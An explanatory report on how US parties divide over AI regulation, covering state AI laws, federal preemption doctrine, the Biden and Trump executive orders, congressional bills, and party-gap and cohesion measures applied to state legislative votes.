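# Party politics and AI regulation in the United States: state laws, Congress and the 2025 executive order on preemption

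## What does federal preemption of state AI laws mean, and how can party division be measured?

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make laws about artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general AI law, though it has acted on particular harms. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 forbids people to publish intimate images of others without consent, including images made with AI. The states have passed far more AI laws, and since 2025 politicians in Washington have argued over whether to stop the states from doing so.

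That argument mixes three questions: whether the companies that build the most powerful AI systems should have to guard against catastrophe, whether businesses that use AI should have to guard against discrimination and harm to consumers, and whether Washington or the states should write the rules. A legislator can want strict rules on catastrophic risk and still think that only Congress should write them, so a vote on preemption is poor evidence of a legislator's views on risk.

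### Who can make AI law

Congress makes federal law by passing statutes. The president acts mainly through federal agencies, which use powers Congress has already given them. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, uses its long-standing power over deceptive business practices against companies that make false claims about their AI products.

According to *Federal Preemption*, a primer written for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), the states have a "police power" that the federal government lacks, a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. A state therefore needs no federal permission to regulate AI, while Congress must point to a specific power in the Constitution.

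The states have used this freedom. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, and reports that 31 states had assigned a committee to study AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes two state laws from 2026. A Connecticut law from May lets the state choose up to five expert bodies to check AI systems against state risk standards, and a Virginia law from April directs a state commission to study the same idea.

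Most of the laws that matter to the dispute over preemption fall into four groups:

- AI safety laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, aim at severe or catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.
- Algorithmic discrimination laws, of which Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example, make developers or users of AI guard against unfair treatment of protected groups in decisions such as hiring.
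- Child safety and chatbot laws set duties for companies whose AI systems converse with minors or act as companions, for instance a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.
- Deepfake laws restrict realistic AI fakes of real people, chiefly in sexual images and election material, and in Tennessee's ELVIS Act also imitations of a person's voice.

Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* calls state AI laws the only enforceable guardrails against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse. This is an overstatement for discrimination and deception, since older federal civil rights and consumer protection statutes still apply when a company uses AI. The claim is much closer to the truth for catastrophic misuse, because Congress has not imposed a general safety duty on developers of frontier models.

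### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It comes from the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Adkins and colleagues sort the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption, where Congress states in a statute that state law is displaced, and two implied forms, field and conflict preemption, where courts infer it.

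The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a clear example of express preemption. It bars states from making laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992, the Supreme Court held that the Act blocked a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise fares.

Field preemption applies where Congress has taken over a whole subject. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state and carry an identity card, because Congress had already created a complete federal system of registration. In 2012 it applied the same reasoning to an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break the federal registration rules. Field preemption therefore invalidates even state laws that agree with federal law. Judges are reluctant to infer it for that reason, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

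The Court once illustrated conflict preemption with a hypothetical about avocados. If federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both laws, and the state law would be preempted. More controversially, a state law can also be preempted because it is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws.

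In all of these cases, judges try to determine what Congress intended. They have often, though not consistently, presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers unless it made that intent clear. Preemption also requires a federal statute or a regulation based on one, and there is little of either on AI.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

If Congress does legislate, it can set a federal floor or a federal ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that leaves states free to be stricter. Federal hazardous-waste law, for example, expressly allows states to impose requirements "more stringent" than the federal ones. A ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules. Congress can create one by banning state requirements that are "in addition to, or different than" its own, as it did for slaughterhouses.

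Courts sometimes treat a federal rule as a ceiling even though Congress never said it was one. In 2000 the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that a carmaker should have installed a driver's airbag. The Court reasoned that federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints, which a state duty to install airbags would have taken away. In a later case about rear seatbelts, federal rules also offered a choice, but the Court let the state claim proceed because that choice had not been an important federal aim. Similar federal rules can therefore leave states with very different amounts of freedom, and a bill's supporters may honestly disagree about how much it would leave them.

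In the debate over AI, a moratorium would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. It need not come with a federal standard. The airline statute is a rough precedent, since Congress used it to bar state rules while removing most of its own. Drafting a moratorium raises a constitutional problem because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states. The Supreme Court avoided this problem for airlines by reading the ban on state rules as a right Congress gave the carriers. An AI moratorium written as a direct ban on states would need a similar reading.

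### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), it has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Presidents mostly address these orders to federal officials, who must carry them out. An order can apply to private parties where a statute allows it, but it does not by itself bind a state legislature.

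Executive orders are also easy to undo. In January 2025 President Donald Trump, a Republican, revoked the main AI order that his Democratic predecessor, Joe Biden, had issued fifteen months earlier. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 (the December 2025 order) directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws that the administration opposes, but it did not repeal any of them. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's note from the following week, advised that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes.

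### Two measures of party division

Claims that a party "supports" or "opposes" AI regulation usually rest on votes or polls. Two simple measures, which go back to the political scientist Stuart Rice's work in the 1920s, make these claims comparable.

The party gap is the distance between the parties. Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, give the formula for a vote, here in percentage points:

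party gap = | % of Democrats voting yes − % of Republicans voting yes |

The vertical bars mean the sign does not matter. The same subtraction works for polls, using the share of each party's voters who take a given side.

Party cohesion is how united one party is. Janda (1980), in *Political Parties*, gives it as:

party cohesion = | % of the party voting yes − % of the party voting no |

It runs from 0, when a party splits down the middle, to 100, when all its members vote the same way.

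Take an invented chamber of 40 Democrats and 60 Republicans that votes on three AI bills.

| Bill | Democrats (yes–no) | Republicans (yes–no) | Party gap | Democratic cohesion | Republican cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36–4 | 24–36 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 38–2 | 57–3 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 20–20 | 30–30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On bill A, 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans vote yes, so the gap between the parties is 50 points. The Democrats are fairly united, with 80 points between their yes and no votes (90 − 10), while the Republicans are split, with a difference of only 20 points (60 − 40). The gap between the parties is zero on both bills B and C, so it doesn't distinguish agreement between the parties on B from division within each party on C.

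Neither number shows why members voted as they did. Cox and Poole point out that such measures rise when party leaders press their members harder, but also when a party's members come to think more alike.

Journalists often use a cruder test. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) counts a "party unity vote" whenever most of one party opposes most of the other. Bill A would qualify, even though it passes only because 24 Republicans vote with the Democrats.

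### What a near-unanimous vote can hide

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the gap between the parties was at most about two percentage points. But a roll call records only each member's choice between two options at one moment. Senators who reject any limit on the states can vote the same way as colleagues who would accept a limit once a federal standard is in place, or who see that the motion will pass anyway.

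There is good evidence that lawmakers' votes don't always match their beliefs. Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don’t Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* (2026) reports a study by Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis of House votes from 1889 to 2022. They estimate that 1% to 3% of votes, all within the majority party, are protests against bills that the member prefers to the status quo. Accounting for these votes moved the estimated positions of a group of left-wing Democrats from the middle of their party to its liberal edge. *Dynamic Party Unity* finds that parties in both houses also keep dissent quieter as elections approach.

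A larger problem is that many proposals never come to a vote. American University's *SPA Professor Examines Agenda Control in House and Senate* describes research finding that proposals the majority party dislikes rarely reach the floor of either chamber. Mid-twentieth-century civil rights legislation is the classic case. *A Dynamic Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for the Partisan Realignment* (2025) recounts that senior southern Democrats blocked most civil rights bills in committee, so scholars had to use speeches, petitions and bill sponsorship to see where members stood. Many bills that pass also leave no record of how each member voted. Clinton and Lapinski (2008) found in *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994* that only 11.9% of the bills that became law had a recorded vote in the House.

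Lopsided votes are common in the Senate. Lee (2026), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, studied Senate roll calls since 1971. In the Congress of 1981–83, 41% of roll calls produced a strongly bipartisan yes. By 2021–23, the share had fallen to 27%.

To explain the fall, Lee built a statistical model in which each senator has a fixed leaning on each of three dimensions. On one dimension, which represents the pull of consensus, all senators have the same leaning. In each vote, each dimension is on, off or reversed, and the sum of the active leanings sets a senator's odds of voting yes. Over the decades, the variety of these combinations shrank by about one bit, equivalent to halving the number of equally likely kinds of vote. A senator's own unpredictability fell by about 0.3 bits. Lee concludes that the choice of what to vote on, and under what rules, accounts for most of the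 rise in party-line voting.

I would not lean hard on that ranking.

The comparison is between one senator's change and a quantity that the whole chamber shares. Lee's own formula for the total adds up the individual terms, which for all 100 senators would come to far more than one bit. The share of votes that were bipartisan does not depend on the model.

Roll Call found that 85.3% of roll calls in Congress in 2025 divided the parties, a record, though routine fights over the president's nominees inflated the figure. In the marathon session on the budget bill, 40 of 43 roll calls divided them, and the 99 to 1 vote on AI was one of the three exceptions. That vote is fair evidence that both parties rejected that particular text on that day, but weak evidence that they agreed about AI.

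### Four meanings of "polarised"

People who call AI policy polarised may mean that political leaders disagree about it. Votes, bill sponsorship and public statements are evidence of whether they do, and the gap between Democratic and Republican legislators measures how much.

Party division may mean that laws differ between Republican-led and Democratic-led states. These differences can have causes other than ideology. For example, the Texas legislature holds a regular session only every second year, and many of the companies that an AI safety law would cover are based in California.

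Party division may mean disagreement among voters, which polls can measure. The views of voters and politicians can change separately. Lee, summarising earlier research, notes that apparent polarisation among voters partly reflects people moving to the party that fits their views, without those views becoming more extreme. There is stronger evidence that divisions have hardened in Congress and the Supreme Court.

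Party division may also mean that voters associate the issue with a party, as many Americans do with gun control or abortion. This can happen before the parties' voters disagree about policy, so a poll that asks only whether people favour a rule won't detect it. Pollsters can look for it by asking which party people trust on AI, or by testing whether support for a proposal changes when they name the party behind it.

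## What did the two parties want from AI regulation before the order?

When Democrats and Republicans first took sides on AI, in 2023 and 2024, their leaders argued over what federal agencies should demand of AI companies, most of all about bias. Preemption was not yet a party issue, and neither party mentioned state laws in the AI section of its 2024 platform.

### Biden's order of October 2023

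Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It covers both catastrophic risk and discrimination, but nearly all the duties it placed directly on AI companies concerned security.

Biden based those duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable models report on their training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The requirements were meant for models that could help amateurs build biological or nuclear weapons, automate serious cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

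Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days. A developer had to report its test results to the government, but did not have to pass the tests or ask permission to release the model.

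On discrimination, Biden mostly told agencies to apply existing laws. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 Biden's order had also led to guidance on the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

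Biden's order mainly treated states as recipients of advice. For example, he asked the Agriculture Department to guide state officials who use automated systems to run benefit programs. He did not try to override state AI laws.

Republican critics objected to both the content of Biden's order and the way he had made it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called it "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures." Adam Thierer, a fellow at a free-market think tank, argued in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not make AI law by decree.

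### What Congress could agree on

In the Senate, Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich worked with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young as the Senate AI Working Group. In 2023, the group held three briefings for senators and then nine forums with outside experts. It published a "roadmap" for legislation in May 2024.

The senators' largest request was for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, according to *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. On safety, they supported standard methods for testing models and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024), funding for the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test powerful models. They also wanted transparency rules, but only ones that would not stifle innovation, according to the privacy association IAPP.

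The senators were vaguer on the subjects that divided their parties. They agreed that existing civil rights and consumer law should apply to AI. They asked committees to look for gaps in that law (Ballard Spahr, 2024) but made no specific recommendation on algorithmic bias (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2024). They also raised the question of whether and when developers should be liable for harm their models cause, but left it for others to answer.

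The House followed a similar course. Its leaders appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. In its December 2024 report, the task force described preemption as a tool that Congress could use in several ways and recommended a study of existing federal and state rules. Both parties had considered preemption, the question that would dominate 2025, and postponed a decision.

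### The 2024 platforms

Donald Trump had settled his position before either group reported. The Washington Times (2024) recounts that at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel Biden's order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) adopted the first promise in its platform the following July. In a two-sentence plank on AI, the party promised to repeal an order that it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and to support development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." GZERO Media observed that the platform did not explain how the order was harmful or what a policy based on free speech would involve. The platform also does not mention catastrophic risk from AI.

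The 2024 Democratic platform included several paragraphs on AI. Democrats promised to invest in the AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate "dangerous capabilities", and credited the Biden administration with working towards extensive tests of powerful models before release. They also promised workers a voice in how employers use AI, a ban on AI voice impersonation, and further protection in fields such as housing and health care. The platform still refers to "President Biden's second term", although Biden had left the race a month before the party approved it in August. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety rules, praised the platform's general themes but criticized its methods in *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024).

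The platforms are therefore good evidence that the parties disagreed about bias and about Biden's order. They are much weaker evidence of disagreement about catastrophic risk, because only one party had written about it.

### Trump's first year back in office

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He set a goal of "global AI dominance", called for systems free from "ideological bias", and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend or revise anything that conflicted with the new goal. The order sets no safety requirements for developers and does not mention state laws.

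The review removed less of Biden's AI policy than the rhetoric implied. Fortune (2025) reported that a Biden directive required federal agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced the directive with a memorandum that dropped much of the language on equity. The office still told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and stop using systems that did not meet the requirements.

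The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The plan says the federal government should not send AI-related funds to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." It does not define "burdensome" or "prudent."

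The plan's specific instructions were narrower. As far as the law allowed, agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider a state's AI rules and limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, was to examine whether state AI rules obstructed its work under a 1934 law.

On bias, the administration reversed Biden's policy. It told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to AI risk. It also wanted the government to buy large language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the same day, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

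Both parties object to bias in AI, but they mostly mean different things by it. Biden worried that software might reject a tenant or job applicant because of race or disability, while Trump worried that developers might build their politics into a chatbot's answers. A company could meet one president's standard and fail the other's. Republicans have sometimes argued that measures against discrimination cause political bias, because developers alter a model's outputs to make them fairer between groups.

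Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, saw the plan as a further break from Biden's focus on safety. That is accurate for legal duties, since Trump had ended the reporting requirement and did not replace it, but less so for research and testing. The White House acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and proposed a defence research program on understanding and controlling them. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. To reduce biological risk, it also wanted to require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary assurances.

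### Three groups of Republicans

Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Cruz, who became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, led the Republicans closest to the technology industry. They argued that the United States is in a race with China and that early rules would slow the country down. They also suspected large companies of wanting regulation. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that onerous rules would unfairly benefit incumbents. In October, Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

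Cruz modeled his approach on the internet policy of the 1990s, when Congress and the Clinton administration left a new industry largely alone. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal regulations.

Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee distrusted the industry. Hawley argued that AI would take working people's jobs and concentrate power in a few firms, and he wanted injured people to be able to sue. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI under an independent federal body. They also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill without a vote in December 2023, Cruz objected.

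Blackburn's main concerns were children and Nashville musicians, whose voices AI can copy. She did not want Congress to preempt state protections before it had passed its own.

A third group of Republicans held state office. In November 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies and said it would stop states from protecting children and from controlling how much power and water data centres use. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas organised fellow Republican governors against the 2025 moratorium. Spencer Cox of Utah, who was friendlier to the industry than DeSantis, had signed a 2024 law that makes some businesses disclose their use of AI and lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

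### Democrats who wanted more rules, and Democrats who worried about them

The Democrats' labour, civil rights and consumer wing focused on harm it believed AI was already causing. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York sponsored the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to have independent auditors check an algorithm for discrimination before and after using it in decisions such as hiring or lending. They reasoned that a rejected applicant can rarely see how the software works, so a right to sue afterwards is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, put jobs first and argued that workers should share the gains from automation.

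Other Democrats feared that poorly designed rules would drive companies away or fix the wrong problem. Schumer called innovation the "north star" of his Senate work. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut threatened to veto a broad AI bill in 2024, partly because he did not want his state to regulate alone. Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's algorithmic discrimination law that May, but he complained of its burden on developers and called for a national approach. He later supported the moratorium proposed in Congress, which put him closer to Cruz on preemption than DeSantis was.

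Democrats disagreed most sharply over catastrophic risk. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against disasters. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public false confidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had criticised it for focusing on hypothetical dangers and neglecting demonstrated ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Her argument is hard to place on a scale from more regulation to less. A year later Newsom signed a lighter AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which relies mainly on disclosure.

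### Agreement and disagreement across party lines

The parties agreed most firmly on sexual deepfakes and child safety. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images after a victim complains. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, and the House then passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. Both opponents were Republicans, so support differed between the parties by about one percentage point.

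Members of both parties also wanted to keep advanced AI chips from China. Biden had restricted their export, and in July 2025 the Trump White House proposed tracking the location of chips and extending controls to more chipmaking equipment. In Congress, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored a measure to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Support was weaker within the administration. On 8 December 2025, three days before he signed the order on state laws, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China.

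Testing frontier models also had support in both parties, but they disagreed about whether to compel companies to take part. Biden required companies to report their test results, while Trump's plan relied on their cooperation. In 2024 Blackburn and Young joined two Democrats in a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. The institute would have tested models by agreement with their developers.

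The parties disagreed most clearly about bias, while liability and new agencies divided members of the same party. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, wanted people to be able to sue AI developers under federal product liability law, as they might sue the maker of a faulty car. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, instead proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors used their models, provided the developers published enough about those models. In 2023 the Republican Lindsey Graham joined Warren in proposing a new federal commission to license the largest technology platforms, but Cruz saw a new regulator as a threat to the industry.

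### Do Republicans oppose AI regulation as such?

The bills that Republicans put their names to before the December 2025 order are a direct test of that claim.

| Bill | Republican sponsors include | What it would require | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (2023) | John Thune | Transparency reports on AI in important decisions; certification of the riskiest systems | Consumer harm and safety |
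| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Mitt Romney | Safeguards for frontier models, under a new federal review office | Catastrophic risk |
| NO FAKES Act (2024, again in 2025) | Marsha Blackburn, Thom Tillis | Consent for AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Deepfakes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Ted Cruz | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Deepfakes |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Josh Hawley | Federal evaluation of advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing it without taking part | Catastrophic risk |
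| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Josh Hawley | Product liability for AI developers | Consumer harm |
| GUARD Act (2025) | Josh Hawley, Katie Britt | Age checks, and a ban on AI companions for minors | Child safety |

The claim is not true in general. Hawley's evaluation bill went further than Biden's order, which had no comparable ban on releasing a model. Thune, who sponsored the earliest bill on the list, became Senate majority leader in January 2025, so not all supporters of these bills were marginal figures in the party.

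The list overstates how many Republicans wanted rules, however, because sponsoring a bill commits a legislator to little. Hawley sponsored three of the seven bills, and every one of them also had a Democratic sponsor. Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law by December 2025. Hawley and Romney each introduced one of the two bills that would have put binding duties on frontier developers to prevent catastrophe, and Romney retired weeks after introducing his.

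The evidence suggests that Republicans in Washington readily supported bans on particular abuses, especially of children, but opposed general duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. None of the seven bills would create such duties. Republicans were split on frontier models, and Sacks's side had more power than Hawley's because Sacks only had to persuade the president, while Hawley needed sixty Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

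## Do state lawmakers vote on AI bills along party lines?

State lawmakers vote along party lines on some AI bills but not others. In 2024, most Democrats in the Colorado House voted for the state's algorithmic discrimination law, and most Republicans voted against it. On several other AI laws, the parties voted almost identically. The kind of law explains much of the difference. Votes are also an incomplete record of the parties' positions, because in most states one party controls the legislature and decides which bills reach the floor.

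### Colorado's discrimination law

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Polis signed in May 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Developers of these systems and businesses that use them must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to the General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. The law presumes that a business has taken reasonable care if it takes certain steps, including assessing the system's impact and reviewing it every year. The business must also let people correct wrong data about themselves and appeal decisions, to a human where feasible. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

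All nine of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. LegiScan's *Roll Call* shows that House Democrats voted 39 to 6 for the bill and House Republicans voted 16 to 2 against it. Thus 87% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans supported it, a gap of 76 percentage points.

The Senate was less divided by the end. It first passed the bill 23 to 11, then approved the House's amended version 28 to 7. Democrats held 23 of the 35 seats, so at least five of the twelve Republicans voted for the final text. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans voting yes was therefore at most 58 percentage points.

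In the same session, the Senate passed HB 24-1468, a bill on a task force for AI and biometric technology. According to LegiScan, Democrats voted 21 to 1 for it and Republicans 7 to 5, a 37-percentage-point gap in support for a bill that mainly arranged for further study. So some Republicans who opposed SB 24-205 may have disliked new state activity on AI in general, whatever they thought of that bill's rules on discrimination.

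SB 24-205 never took effect in its original form. Legislators postponed it, and in May 2026 they passed a narrower replacement by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

### AI safety laws in California and New York

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's main AI safety bills. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

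SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, dropped the ban on release. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger.

Two California Senate votes on AI bills fit a party-line split, but the totals alone don't prove one. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting. Even a total this lopsided can hide a party split, because a California bill needs a majority of all seats, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The chamber had 32 Democrats and 8 Republicans, and the total would be the same if every Democrat had voted yes and almost every Republican had abstained. The Senate's final vote on SB 53, 29 to 8,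 would also fit a party-line split, since Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was sponsored by two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, but won Republican votes in both chambers. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The Senate approved it 58 to 1. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans voted for it. The Assembly approved it 119 to 22. Democrats held 103 seats there, so at least 16 Republicans voted for it.

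The Republicans who voted for New York's bill supported a stricter version than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, first proposed replacing nearly all of it with text modelled on California's SB 53, while technology companies lobbied against the bill. She signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment, cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

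In both states, a Democratic governor did more to weaken AI safety legislation than Republican legislators did. Republicans held too few seats in either legislature to block a bill that Democrats supported.

### Laws from Texas and Tennessee

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). An early version built on Colorado's law and would have made companies document their use of AI, according to *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* (Langehennig, 2025). Capriglione dropped most of the duties on private companies before the legislature passed TRAIGA in 2025.

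The final law bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage suicide or produce sexual images of children. It also restricts how state agencies use AI and lets companies test products under relaxed rules.

Texas's TRAIGA also forbids discrimination, but only if it is intentional. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden's 2026 memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a system's unequal effect on a protected group does not by itself show intent. Suppose a hiring tool rejects far more women than men, although nobody designed it to. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the developer and the employer would have had to guard against that foreseeable risk, while in Texas the unequal result alone would not break the law.

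The Texas House passed an earlier version of TRAIGA 146 to 3, and the Senate then passed the bill 31 to 0. Texas Democrats may have preferred a law like Colorado's, but they could not have passed one, so their choice was between TRAIGA and no law.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 passed the state House 93 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0. The Republican majority leaders of both chambers sponsored it, and the state's music industry wanted it. The law adds a property right in a person's voice to the older rights in name and likeness, and it allows lawsuits against those who distribute software made mainly to imitate a person without permission.

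The table shows the two measures of party division for one vote on each bill, excluding members who did not vote. Where only the vote total is available, the number of members each party has sometimes limits the possible figures. A dash marks a vote whose total is consistent with very different party splits.

| Bill and chamber | Main concern | Yes–no | Party gap | Democratic cohesion | Republican cohesion |
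|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, House | Discrimination | 41–22 | 76 | 73 | 78 |
| Colorado HB 24-1468, Senate | Task force | 28–6 | 37 | 91 | 17 |
| California SB 1047, Senate (first vote) | Catastrophic risk | 32–1 | – | – | – |
| California SB 53, Senate (final vote) | Catastrophic risk | 29–8 | – | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate | Catastrophic risk | 58–1 | Under 6 | At least 94 | At least 88 |
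| Texas TRAIGA, Senate | Deliberate misuse | 31–0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tennessee ELVIS Act, House | Deepfakes | 93–0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Democrats and Republicans differed most on the law that made companies look for unintentional discrimination. The New York vote shows that Republicans will sometimes support binding rules on catastrophic risk, at least in a state where they are used to being in the minority. Seven votes in five states are too few to separate the effect of a law's subject from that of each state's politics.

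### What larger samples of votes show

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022, with more than 1,700 individual votes. Two coders read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it was meant to protect the public from misuse of AI or illegal discrimination, or to promote equal opportunity. Most of the other bills were about economic development, like a 2020 Utah bill that created an AI partnership between universities and businesses.

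The researchers then estimated how a legislator's party affected the chance of a yes vote, allowing for ideology and conditions in the state. On consumer protection bills, being a Republican lowered that chance from 99.8% to 84%. On the other bills, they found no clear difference between the parties. Even on consumer protection, most Republicans voted yes, partly because leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to fail.

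Parinandi and colleagues also report that votes on AI became more partisan over the period, and that by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on other subjects. This result is less secure because the formula printed in the paper halves the difference between the two parties' cohesion. Under it, a vote in which every Democrat opposed every Republican would score zero, since both parties would be perfectly united. Colorado's House vote on SB 24-205 would score about 2 points, despite a 76-point gap between the parties. If the researchers calculated the index as printed, it doesn't measure conflict between the parties. Their estimates for individual legislators don't depend on the index.

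*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how party conflict starts, using the hearings, debates and votes behind four AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

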